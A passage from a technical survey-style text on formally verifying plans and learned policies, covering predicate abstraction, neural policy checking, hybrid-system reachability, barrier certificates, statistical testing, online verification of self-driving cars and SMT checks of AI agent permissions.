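The same question isn't enough to prove the unguarded drone's plan safe in calm air, just as b ≥ 10 wasn't. The group "at least 10" includes a level of 12, which no real flight reaches, so the search reports a *spurious* counterexample, a violation that can't occur.

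A second question, whether b + 6k is at least 100, removes it. Here k again counts the completed legs, so the question links the battery to the drone's progress, as the stronger invariant b = 100 − 6k does. With both questions, the search finds no violation.

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this process. A program starts with few or no questions, searches the abstract model and tests whether any violation it finds can really occur. If a violation cannot occur, the program adds questions that rule it out and searches again. When a search finds no violation, the groups it reached together form an invariant, which is often the hardest part of a deductive proof to find.

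If an abstraction groups states by their answers to m yes/no questions, it can still produce up to 2ᵐ abstract states. It therefore helps only if a few questions are enough to separate safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour.

### Neural policies in planning tasks

Neural networks add their own combinatorial explosion. Many consist of *ReLU* neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each neuron can therefore behave in two ways, so a network with 128 of them has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of behaviour. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that even checking whether a network can pick a forbidden action somewhere in a given region of inputs is NP-hard. Most of the approaches it surveys check only single decisions. Only three in its comparison table cover several steps, although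 a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step can still accumulate errors that lead to a collision.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) compares three ways of checking whole runs. The neural networks being checked had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. They controlled a racing car, stacked six or eight blocks, solved a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, or drove a truck across a bridge with a weight limit. In the block and tile tasks, moves could fail, and the checkers treated these failures as nondeterministic. Each check was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

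Enumerating every state the policy could reach took less than a second for the racing car, which has a small state space, but ran out of memory on all the other tasks.

Bounded model checking quickly found some violations that took one to three steps. Otherwise it made little progress, because each step adds another copy of the network to the formula. With six blocks, it covered six steps for the smallest network and four for the largest. On the sliding puzzle with the largest network, it could not complete one step.

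Predicate abstraction needs many solver calls, but each involves only one decision and therefore one copy of the network. It proved the block-stacking policies safe once the questions captured everything except the cost of moves. On the sliding puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe. For the racing car, it proved nothing until the questions distinguished every state, at which point the abstraction no longer reduced the number of states to check.

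With too few questions, each solver call covered a large region of inputs and took a long time, while too many questions made the number of abstract states explode. At finer levels of detail, checking a policy could be faster than checking the planning model without one, because the policy avoids many states that the model allows.

The researchers had chosen these questions by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice with counterexample-guided refinement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Neural policies required a new kind of refinement because an abstract run can be spurious even if all its actions are possible. The network may choose the required action in one state of a group but not in the state that the run reaches. The program then adds questions that separate those two states.

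The new tool proved 14 of 27 policies safe and found violations in six. It could not decide the other seven within 12 hours. The researchers also translated the same tasks for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its algorithms. Five of these can in principle prove safety, but none proved any policy safe. nuXmv wasn't designed for neural networks, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on other plans.

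The algorithms in nuXmv were more competitive at finding violations. On three of the six unsafe policies, at least one of them was 10 to 100 times faster than the new tool. All the violations occurred within four steps, which suits bounded search.

Abstraction can also reach its limits quickly. For the smallest networks in the simpler version of the block-stacking task, the proof took 9 seconds with four blocks, about 4 minutes with six, and 8 hours with eight. There are 73 ways to stack four blocks, 4,051 for six and 394,353 for eight, not counting the costs that the model also tracks. The tool usually struggled once it needed more than about 80 questions.

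Neither experiment included statistical testing. A tester with a simulator and the original probabilities of failed moves could sample runs with eight blocks using little more computation than runs with four. The tester also wouldn't need the network's weights, which predicate abstraction requires, as Mazouni and colleagues note. But sampling could only estimate an upper limit on how often the policy fails, not prove that it never does.

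### Exploring only what the policy reaches

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) builds a model state by state, without translating the network into a formula. Starting from the initial state, the program runs the network to see what the policy would do, adds the states that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. A model checker then computes exact probabilities for the resulting model. The method is limited by the number of states the policy can reach, and hardly at all by the size of the network.

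In one task, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. When it always took the action its network rated most probable, it could reach 625 states, and the check took 1.5 seconds. When it chose actions at random according to the network's probabilities, it could reach all 15,625 states in the model, and the check took 22 minutes. The probability of a collision within the time limit was 0.84 in both cases.

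The smaller model can be badly misleading if the agent chooses at random. In a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the probability of a collision was 0 when the agent always took the most probable action and 1 when it chose at random. An operator can therefore use the smaller model only if the agent will always take the most probable action when it runs.

### Thirty actions and five thousand nodes

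For language model agents, Dantas and colleagues write in their survey that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) reports checking graphs with 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. These figures do not contradict each other, because an action in one of those plans is very different from a node in one of those graphs.

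Many software frameworks describe an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a stage, such as classifying an email or waiting for human approval, and arrows show which stages can follow. Agentproof extracts this graph automatically from programs written for four such frameworks. The graph leaves out the content of the emails, the arguments of the tool calls and the state of any database. A graph with 5,000 nodes therefore gives a model with only 5,000 states, fewer than the 8,192 possible combinations of 13 yes-or-no facts.

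A plan with 30 actions, each with two possible outcomes, has 2³⁰ possible runs, or about 1.1 billion. Because each outcome can change the facts that describe the world, a checker that tracks those changes may have to distinguish nearly as many states.

VAL has been used to check fixed plans written in PDDL on tasks that need more than a thousand steps, so thirty actions is not a general limit on checking plans. The survey's range comes from Ramani and colleagues' experiments, in which a language model translated each plan into a formal model.

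Agentproof can work quickly because its checks are simple. One check finds dead ends, such as a stage that drafts a reply but has no arrow to the stage that sends it. Another removes all human approval stages from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, some path bypasses approval. An efficient program can run such checks in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

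To check a rule about order, the checker must track a little of what has already happened. Suppose a human must review each drafted email before the agent drafts another. The checker only needs to track which of three conditions holds: a review is pending, no review is pending, or the agent has already broken the rule. It searches all combinations of a node and one of these conditions, at most 15,000 for a graph with 5,000 nodes. The number of combinations can still explode if a single rule combines many others, since ten rules of this size have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint conditions. If all ten rules must hold, the checker can avoid this by testing them one at a time.

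The survey by Dantas and colleagues lists the 5,000-node speed measurement under searches that combine a graph with a rule about order, but Xavier and colleagues made that measurement only for structural checks, such as finding dead ends, on artificial graphs. Their 18 example workflows had 5 to 12 nodes, and their largest search with a rule about order covered 24 combinations. The method should handle larger graphs, since the amount of work is easy to calculate, but the experiments don't show that it finds faults in large real workflows.

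A workflow graph is also an abstraction. It groups all situations in which the agent is at the same stage, and it treats every arrow as possible. This can produce false alarms about paths the agent could never take, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often. The graph can't express a rule that depends on data, such as allowing cancellations only within 24 hours of booking. *Soteria* can check that rule because it keeps formulas about the data, but its verification takes correspondingly more computation.

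Agentproof also needs the complete graph in advance, while many agents decide what to do as they go. Dantas and colleagues suggest dividing long plans into segments, each with its own contract. *Soteria*'s library of verified sub-plans already works this way. Ten segments with ten yes-or-no facts each have up to 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, but checking the segments separately covers only 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240. Separate checking works only if each contract includes everything the other segments rely on.

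## How can plans be checked when states are continuous?

Until now, each of the drone's attempts has used exactly 6 units of battery, so the guarded drone could reach only 135 combinations of legs completed and battery level. If an attempt can use any amount between 5.8 and 6.2 units, a single attempt can end in infinitely many battery levels. Positions, speeds and temperatures also vary continuously, so a search that lists states one at a time would never finish. A checker has to analyze whole regions of states at once or sample some of the runs.

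### What undecidability rules out

Many plans combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a drone switches from flying to hovering. The usual model is a *hybrid automaton*, which has a finite number of modes, rules for how fast each variable can change in each mode, and jumps between modes. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level either falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on the position of a valve.

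An algorithm can always determine whether a system with continuous states can reach a given set of states if every variable's rate of change stays within fixed limits, no rule compares two variables that change at different rates, and each variable is reset whenever the limits on its rate change. Most physical plans don't meet the last condition. For example, a drone uses its battery faster when flying than when hovering, but switching to hovering doesn't reset the battery level.

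Without that condition, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This holds even if the model has only clocks and a single stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause. Such a model can simulate any computer program and reach a certain state exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

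Henzinger and Raskin (2000) showed in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* that the question remained undecidable even when they represented each computation by a bundle of slightly different runs. Some researchers had hoped that a more realistic model would remove the problem, because the imitation relied on infinitely precise timing.

Despite these results, a tool can still prove that a particular plan is safe, but every tool must sometimes fail to finish, answer "unknown" or settle for an easier question. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) proves that if a system can reach a region, and could still do so after any sufficiently small disturbance, then a proof of this exists and an algorithm can find it. A search for such a violation will therefore eventually find one if it exists, but may run forever if the plan is safe.

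### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* proves safety for unlimited time by separating the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state x. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state its three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
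- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B is decreasing as the system moves.

If fᵢ(x) is the rate at which the variable xᵢ changes, the third condition requires Σ (∂B/∂xᵢ) · fᵢ(x) < 0 at those points. Together, the conditions rule out every violation, because a run from an initial state to an unsafe one would have to cross the boundary B = 0 upwards, and B is falling wherever B = 0.

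Suppose the drone's motor starts at a temperature T between 20 and 50 °C and must never reach 80 °C. Its current heats it by 4 degrees a minute, and the surrounding air, at 20 °C, cools it in proportion to the difference:

dT/dt = 4 − 0.1(T − 20).

The function B(T) = T − 70 satisfies all three conditions. It is at least 10 in every unsafe state and at most −20 in every initial one. It is zero only at 70 °C, where the temperature falls by 5 − 4 = 1 degree a minute. The motor therefore never gets hotter than 70 °C. The same argument works if the heating varies unpredictably, as long as it stays below 5 degrees a minute.

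A failed certificate doesn't mean that a plan is dangerous, because a badly chosen function can fail even when the plan is safe. For example, B(T) = T − 55 fails because the motor settles at 60 °C, so its temperature is still rising by half a degree a minute at the 55 °C boundary.

*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* notes that barrier certificates don't require computing which states are reachable. It also extends them to random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. The main difficulty is finding B. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) describes the original definition, which required that B never increase anywhere, not just at the boundary. This makes an automatic search easier but rules out simple functions such as T − 70, which increases while a motor at 30 °C warms up. Numerical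 solvers also round their results, so someone has to recheck the three conditions exactly before relying on the certificate.

A neural network can serve as B if the system is too complicated for a simple formula. Earlier methods trained the network on sampled states, tried to verify the conditions, and retrained it if verification failed. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead train it on whole sets of states. Their training error can reach zero only if all three conditions hold everywhere, so reaching zero proves the conditions without a separate verification step.

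### Differential invariants in KeYmaera X

A *differential invariant* is a condition that continuous motion preserves. A checker can prove one by calculating how fast the quantities in it change, without solving the equations of motion. Suppose the drone uses 2 units of battery per kilometre. If d is the distance flown, v the speed and b the battery charge, then d changes at rate v and b at rate −2v. The sum b + 2d changes at rate −2v + 2v = 0, so it stays at its starting value of 100. On a route of 40 kilometres, the battery therefore can't fall below 20, whatever speeds the planner chooses.

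As in the discrete model, b ≥ 10 wouldn't be enough by itself, because the invariant has to link the battery to the drone's progress. A hovering drone uses battery without covering any distance, so a plan that allows hovering would also need a limit on time.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems with continuous states. Its models are short programs that alternate between a controller's decisions and differential equations. The user or the tool supplies an invariant, and the prover checks that it holds through every decision and every period of continuous change between decisions. KeYmaera X passes the remaining formulas, which are about real numbers, to external programs such as Z3 and Wolfram Engine, so its proofs depend on those programs being correct.

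*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem-proving results from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that compares tools for continuous and hybrid systems without ranking them. KeYmaera X proved 85 of 141 nonlinear examples without help, up from 59 in 2025, and took 1.7 seconds on average. It proved 101 with proof scripts written by people. A second tool, HHLPy, proved 103 after users supplied the invariants. For most of the remaining examples, its users had found no suitable invariant.

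The competition also included eight larger case studies on train control, aircraft collision avoidance and robot collision avoidance. KeYmaera X proved five of them automatically and all eight with scripts. No script took longer than 32 seconds to check, not counting the time spent writing it.

### Computing reachable sets

A tool can avoid the search for an invariant by computing where the system can go within a fixed time. It starts with the set of all permitted initial states. For each short time step, it computes one set that contains every state the system could be in at the end of the step, and another that contains every state it could pass through during the step. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region before the time limit, or *horizon*, the plan is safe up to that limit. This method is the continuous counterpart of bounded model checking.

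The exact reachable set usually has a complicated shape, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the larger set avoids the unsafe region, the exact one does too, so the tool can't miss a violation. If the larger set overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap may contain only states the system can't reach. The tool must then report "unknown" or find an actual run that enters the unsafe region.

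Reachable sets also grow because uncertainty about the state grows. A drone that starts within a 1-metre stretch and flies at 9 to 11 metres per second may be anywhere in a 21-metre stretch after ten seconds. Over-approximation adds further growth, even when the true set stays the same size. For a weight on a spring, position and speed (in suitable units) trace out a circle, so an upright square of possible states rotates without changing size. Suppose that after every eighth of a turn, a tool replaces its current set with an upright box that encloses it. Each box has to be √2 times as wide as the previous one, so after one full turn the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is back where it started.

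Tools avoid much of this error by using better shapes. A *zonotope*, for example, is a centre point plus line segments along which the state may vary, and it can rotate without added error. Nonlinear motion still causes errors because the tool has to approximate it and add a margin. Dividing the initial set into smaller pieces reduces these errors, but the number of pieces multiplies with each variable. Splitting the range of each of 12 variables into ten would produce a trillion pieces.

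### Allowing a small numerical error

Another approach is to accept a small, known error in exchange for a definite answer. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that the problem becomes decidable for a wide range of hybrid systems if the user chooses an error δ and limits both the number of jumps and the time. The procedure then reports either that the system is safe within those limits or that it could become unsafe if its rules and the unsafe region were relaxed by δ.

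The answer "safe" holds exactly for the original model. The other answer may be a false alarm, but only if the plan is close to failing. With δ = 0.1, the procedure might reject a flight whose battery never falls below 10.05, but an operator would probably not want to launch that flight anyway.

This is consistent with Henzinger and Raskin, whose systems can run for an unlimited time. A decidable problem can still be slow to solve. For linear and polynomial systems, the difficulty ranges from NP-complete to a class believed to be harder, so solving time may grow exponentially in the worst case.

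### When a neural network chooses the actions

If a neural network controls the drone, the tool has to determine which actions the network could output for the states in the current reachable set. The simplest method passes a range of values through the network one neuron at a time. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(x + 1), and the output is the first minus the second. The first neuron's range is 0 to 1 and the second's is 1 to 2, so the method gives an output range of −2 to 0. The output is actually always −1, but the method treats the two ranges as independent even though both neurons depend on the same x.

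Better methods track this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input. In the example, they give exactly −1. They become inexact where a ReLU neuron may switch between its two behaviours, since no straight line fits both.

Errors then build up from one decision to the next. If the range of actions is too wide, the next reachable set is also too wide, and the network receives a wider range of inputs at the next step. Marzari and colleagues identify this growth as a weakness of reachability analysis for learned policies, and note that dividing the set to control the growth limits how far the method scales.

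*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 systems with neural controllers, all on the same hardware. The selected results below show how long each successful proof took.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | All four tools: 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Three tools: 7 to 11 s |
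| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA: 33 s; CROWN-Reach: 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | CORA: 412 s; CROWN-Reach: 135 s |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | All four tools: 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No proof |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach, another tool, could prove the controller correct only after the researchers narrowed the initial ranges by a factor of 100.

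The two robot controllers are the same size, but CORA verified the robust one about 180 times faster. That controller was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. A developer who intends to verify a policy can therefore save a lot of time by training it with verification in mind.

The docking problem has only four state variables, and its controller appears correct in simulation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying it to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. At the nearest and fastest permitted start, the speed is also very close to that limit (0.396 against 0.403), so even a small over-approximation causes a false alarm. JuliaReach succeeded when the researchers halved the range of starting speeds.

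Frequent decisions also make verification harder. One controller had to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making 50 decisions a second. CORA proved the controller correct only for ranges of starting states 40% as wide as the original ones, and the proof took almost four minutes.

Finding a violation was usually much quicker. Three tools showed within 7 seconds that an airplane controller with 12 state variables violated its specification. JuliaReach did so by starting from the highest permitted value of every variable.

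None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. Many robot policies are far larger. Marzari and colleagues add that transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify because their attention mechanism doesn't fit the usual approximations and their decisions depend on a history of varying length. This difficulty doesn't arise when a language model has already written the plan, because the actions are fixed and the tool only has to analyze the physical motion and any simpler controller that carries them out.

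### Sampling continuous runs

Statistical testing needs the same number of runs for continuous systems as for discrete ones. The 2,995 failure-free runs that rule out a failure rate of 0.001 are enough for both a pendulum with two state variables and a quadrotor with 12.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues, however, write that the number of simulations needed to cover the whole state space grows exponentially with the number of variables. Covering the state space is much harder than estimating a failure rate. A grid with ten starting points along each of 12 variables has a trillion points, and a plan that works from all of them could still fail from a point between them.

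A narrow dangerous region is therefore easy to miss. Suppose a plan fails only if four of its starting values each lie in a particular tenth of their range. If the tester draws the values uniformly and independently, one run in 10,000 fails on average, and 2,995 runs reveal no failure with probability 0.74. The test's conclusion is still correct, since the failure rate is below 0.001. But every flight fails if the real launch site lies inside that region.

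Simulators can also miss a violation within a run. If a simulator checks for collisions ten times a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between checks, so the simulator can miss a collision with a cable.

Testers can search deliberately for narrow regions where the plan fails. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, which measures by what margin a run satisfies its specification. If the battery must stay at 10 or above, this margin, called *robustness*, is the lowest level reached minus 10. A search program can try to lower the robustness from run to run until it becomes negative, meaning the requirement was violated. A search that finds no violation doesn't guarantee that none exists, and its runs can't count towards a failure-rate estimate because the program didn't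 draw them at random.

For single decisions, sampling can also help map where a network goes wrong. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for finding all the inputs that lead an aircraft collision-avoidance network to an unsafe choice. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

### Replacing the continuous state space with a grid

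An engineer can also divide the continuous state space into a finite number of cells and use an ordinary model checker. The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables, which is the continuous version of state explosion. Halving the width of every cell doubles the number of cells if there is one variable, but multiplies it by 4,096 if there are 12.

The result may also be wrong if the engineer rounds each state to the nearest grid point. Suppose the drone's battery level is rounded to a multiple of 5 after every attempt. An attempt from 100 leaves 94, which becomes 95, and the next leaves 89, which becomes 90. Every attempt in the model therefore uses 5 units instead of 6. In the model, the drone can make 18 attempts before its battery falls below 10, but the real drone can make only 15.

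The engineer can get a result that carries over to the original system by treating the cells like the groups in predicate abstraction and including a step from each cell to every cell that any of its states could reach.

With cells 5 units wide, this rule greatly overstates the drone's battery use. An attempt that starts between 90 and 95 ends between 84 and 89, which overlaps two cells, and the checker must allow for the lower one. In the worst case, every attempt appears to use 10 units, so the checker reports a violation on the tenth attempt, when the real battery would still be at 40. Smaller cells reduce the error, and in this example cells 1 unit wide remove it completely, because the 6 units each attempt uses are a whole number of cells.

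An engineer who prefers rounding can add a safety margin instead. Each rounding changes the level by at most 2.5 units, so the error over 15 attempts can reach 37.5. The result also holds for the unrounded model if the level in the rounded model never falls below 47.5.

Dividing time into steps needs similar care. In the ARCH-COMP pendulum problem, the network chooses an action every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next choice. Three tools proved that this controller met its specification. A fourth, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the controller violated the specification. The two results can both be right because they apply to different models.

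Reducing the choices in a model can also hide violations. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem from the same competition, the pilot may respond to most instructions with any of three accelerations. Some tools couldn't follow every combination, so the rules allowed them to assume a fixed way of choosing. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the flight safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer together.

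A finite model can also give a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study neural policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a continuous state. They group similar states and compute lower and upper limits on the probability of each action in each group. A model checker then finds the highest failure probability that these limits allow within a fixed number of steps. Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability is never higher, whichever state in the group the run starts from. If the groups are too large, the limits are too far apart to give a useful result, so their program splits the groups where the uncertainty is greatest.

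## What can be checked in the time available?

Smaller cells, longer horizons and more samples all improve the result of a check, but they take more time, and the check has to finish before the plan starts. A checker can run overnight on a plan for tomorrow's delivery flight, but it has only 50 milliseconds in a car that replans 20 times a second.

### Results from an interrupted check

An interrupted proof usually gives no guarantee. The proof for the guarded drone, which lands when its battery is below 16, consists of three verification conditions. If the prover has confirmed only two of them when time runs out, the third may be false and the plan unsafe. A search that has visited 134 of the drone's 135 reachable combinations may have missed the only bad one. A single counterexample found before the interruption is still enough to reject the plan.

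Stopping a bounded check that tries limits of 0, 1, 2 and so on loses only the work on the current limit. If the operator stops it during n = 13, it has already shown that no run violates the specification in its first 12 steps. An exhaustive search gives the same kind of result when stopped early if it explores states in order of their distance from the start. A tool that computes reachable sets will have covered the time up to its last completed step.

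Such a partial result is useful if the plan can stop safely at that point. Suppose the solver has finished n = 15 for the drone's original, unsafe plan when time runs out. The operator can let the drone make up to fifteen attempts and then land it wherever it is, which is in effect the guarded plan and is safe.

Stopping a statistical test early gives a weaker limit on the failure rate. A tester who planned 2,995 clean runs but has time for only 300 can rule out failure rates above 1% instead of 0.1%, still at 95% confidence. If the tester is estimating the failure rate instead, completing only a quarter of the planned runs roughly doubles the margin of error.

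### When to stop a statistical test

These limits are valid only if the results don't influence when the test stops. To rule out failure rates of 1% or more at 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Each rule is sound if the tester commits to it in advance. But a tester who switches to the second rule if the first isn't met, and then to the third, gives a bad plan three chances to pass. A plan that fails exactly 1% of the time then passes with probability 9.3% instead of 5%. If the tester could keep switching forever, the plan would be certain to pass eventually.

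A deadline avoids this problem, but it can introduce another if failed runs take longer than successful ones. Suppose a tester starts 100 simulated agents at once. Successful agents finish within a minute, while failing ones keep retrying for ten. If the tester stops after five minutes and counts only finished runs, the measured failure rate will be zero. The tester can prevent this by counting every unfinished run as a failure.

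Stopping early to reject a plan is always safe, because it can't let a bad plan through. Stopping Wald's sequential test at a deadline is also safe if the tester rejects every plan that is still undecided, although this rejects more good plans. With confidence sequences, the tester can stop at any time and still have a valid interval, but the intervals are somewhat wider than those for a fixed number of runs.

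### Checking a car's plans while it drives

*Online verification* checks each new plan while the system is running. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated it in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Pek, Manzinger and colleagues extended it to city traffic (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020). They aim for *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

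A companion paper by Pek and Althoff, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describes each cycle:

1. A planner proposes an intended trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do. Any program can do this, including a neural network.
2. A prediction program computes all the places that each road user could lawfully occupy at each moment.
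3. The verifier finds the last point on the intended trajectory at which the car could still avoid a collision.
4. From that point, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory* that stays clear of all the predicted places. This trajectory has to end in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to that point. Otherwise it keeps to the last verified trajectory, including its fail-safe ending.

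The safety argument is an induction over cycles. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle, it has either a newly verified trajectory or the previous one, which is still valid. If a check takes too long, the car may have to brake or swerve, but it always has a verified trajectory to follow.

Simple formulas help to keep the checks fast. If the car drives at speed v, brakes at rate a and needs time δ to react, and the vehicle in front drives at speed v′ and can brake at a rate a′ that is at least as high, the safe distance is

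v²/(2a) − v′²/(2a′) + vδ.

In the experiments, a was 4 m/s², a′ was 5 m/s² and δ was 0.3 seconds. With these values, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs a gap of 9 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed and 28 metres behind a stationary one. Swerving around the stationary vehicle takes about 1.2 seconds and 17 metres, so if the next lane is free, the car can wait longer before swerving than it could before braking.

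Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, using foam dummies and simulated road users, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side, and the car still stopped in front of an obstacle. In the three scenarios they describe in detail, verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds.

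To measure how often the method would reject a plan in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. A human drove, and the verifier later checked the driver's actions as if they were a planner's. Prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and fail-safe planning took 16. On the drive with the most rejections, the verifier rejected 101 of 6,157 trajectories (1.64%).

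| Reason for rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Numerical error in the solver | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the rejections were wrong, but a faster computer would not have prevented most of these errors. In 40 of the 54 cases, the verifier lacked information about priority rules or the map. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. These trajectories came from a human, so an automated planner might have a different rejection rate.

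The rejection rate also depends on how far ahead the verifier has to predict. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the area other road users might occupy grows with time, so a longer prediction makes rejection more likely. Gentler braking requires a longer prediction, since a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 3.5 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

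### Coarse answers first

The computing time depends on the number of other road users, which Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, note can range from a few to more than 100 at a busy urban intersection. Their verifier saves time by starting with a coarse prediction and refining it only if necessary, rather than by ignoring some road users, which would make the car less safe.

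The verifier has three models of how another vehicle might move. The simplest limits only the vehicle's speed, so a vehicle with a top speed of 50 km/h could be anywhere within about 24 metres after 1.7 seconds. The second also limits acceleration, and the third assumes that the vehicle follows its lane. Each model's prediction contains every place the vehicle could be, so if the car's trajectory avoids the coarsest prediction, the verifier can stop. If not, it computes the next model's prediction and keeps only the places that both allow.

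The verifier also reuses predictions from the previous cycle. If it has already computed where a vehicle could be between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds from now, that result still holds for the same moments in the next cycle, as long as the vehicle has obeyed the assumed rules. New sensor data can only rule out some of those positions. The verifier therefore often has to compute only the last 0.1 seconds of the new prediction.

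At an intersection with three other vehicles, this took 12 milliseconds, about eight times faster than computing every prediction in full. Two of the vehicles needed only the simplest model, while the third needed all three models. For a lane change on a motorway, it took 3 milliseconds, about 47 times faster than the full computation. If the verifier can't approve a trajectory in time, the car follows its fail-safe trajectory.

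This method gives useful results even if it is interrupted, because each coarse check is a complete proof. Extra time reduces false alarms but isn't needed for soundness. Gruber and Althoff point out that simulation can't use this approach, because the approach depends on covering all possible movements.

Later systems use fail-safe trajectories with other kinds of planners. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a driving manoeuvre must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with the intended one. *SanDRA* (2025) applies online verification to a language model's driving decisions and computes the fail-safe solutions in parallel. The language model can take longer to decide than a conventional planner, because the car already has a verified trajectory to follow.

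### Moving slow work offline

Work that doesn't depend on the current situation can be done before the time limit starts, as with *Soteria*'s library of verified sub-plans. Similarly, some vehicle planners join together *motion primitives*, short pieces of trajectory that engineers compute in advance. Pek and Althoff note that computing these in advance lets engineers use vehicle models that are too complex to run while driving. But a planner limited to a fixed set of pieces may fail to find a way through a tight gap, so they compute their fail-safe trajectories from scratch.

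Like a proved generalized plan, a policy verified for many starting states needs only a quick test before each task. For the sliding-puzzle policy checked with predicate abstraction, a program could look up which group of starting states a new puzzle belongs to and not use the policy if that group is one of the 61 without a proof.

A checker can also store its verdicts and reuse them when the same plan comes up again with the same model and specification. If a verdict relies on a fact that can change, such as whether a passenger has already flown, the system must check that fact again just before execution.

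After a small change, a deductive verifier has to recheck only the conditions that the change affects. Suppose a new motor makes each of the drone's attempts use 7 units of battery instead of 6. Of the three verification conditions, only the one about attempts depends on this figure, and it is now false because an attempt that starts at 16 ends at 9. Raising the guard to 17 fixes it, and the proofs for the start and the landing need only the new guard substituted. Statistical testing saves less work, since even a small change to a plan can affect every run.

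### Checking changes to an agent's permissions

An agent that works for hours or days may need a permission that nobody foresaw, such as access to another website. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes how NVIDIA uses an SMT solver to check changes to an agent's permissions, because permission review breaks down at the scale on which agents work. According to NVIDIA, its policy prover either proves that the modelled permissions stay within a boundary the operator has set or finds a specific action that exceeds it.

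Such a check can be a single formula. If New(r) means that the proposed rules allow request r, and Limit(r) means that the boundary allows it, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

New(r) ∧ ¬Limit(r).

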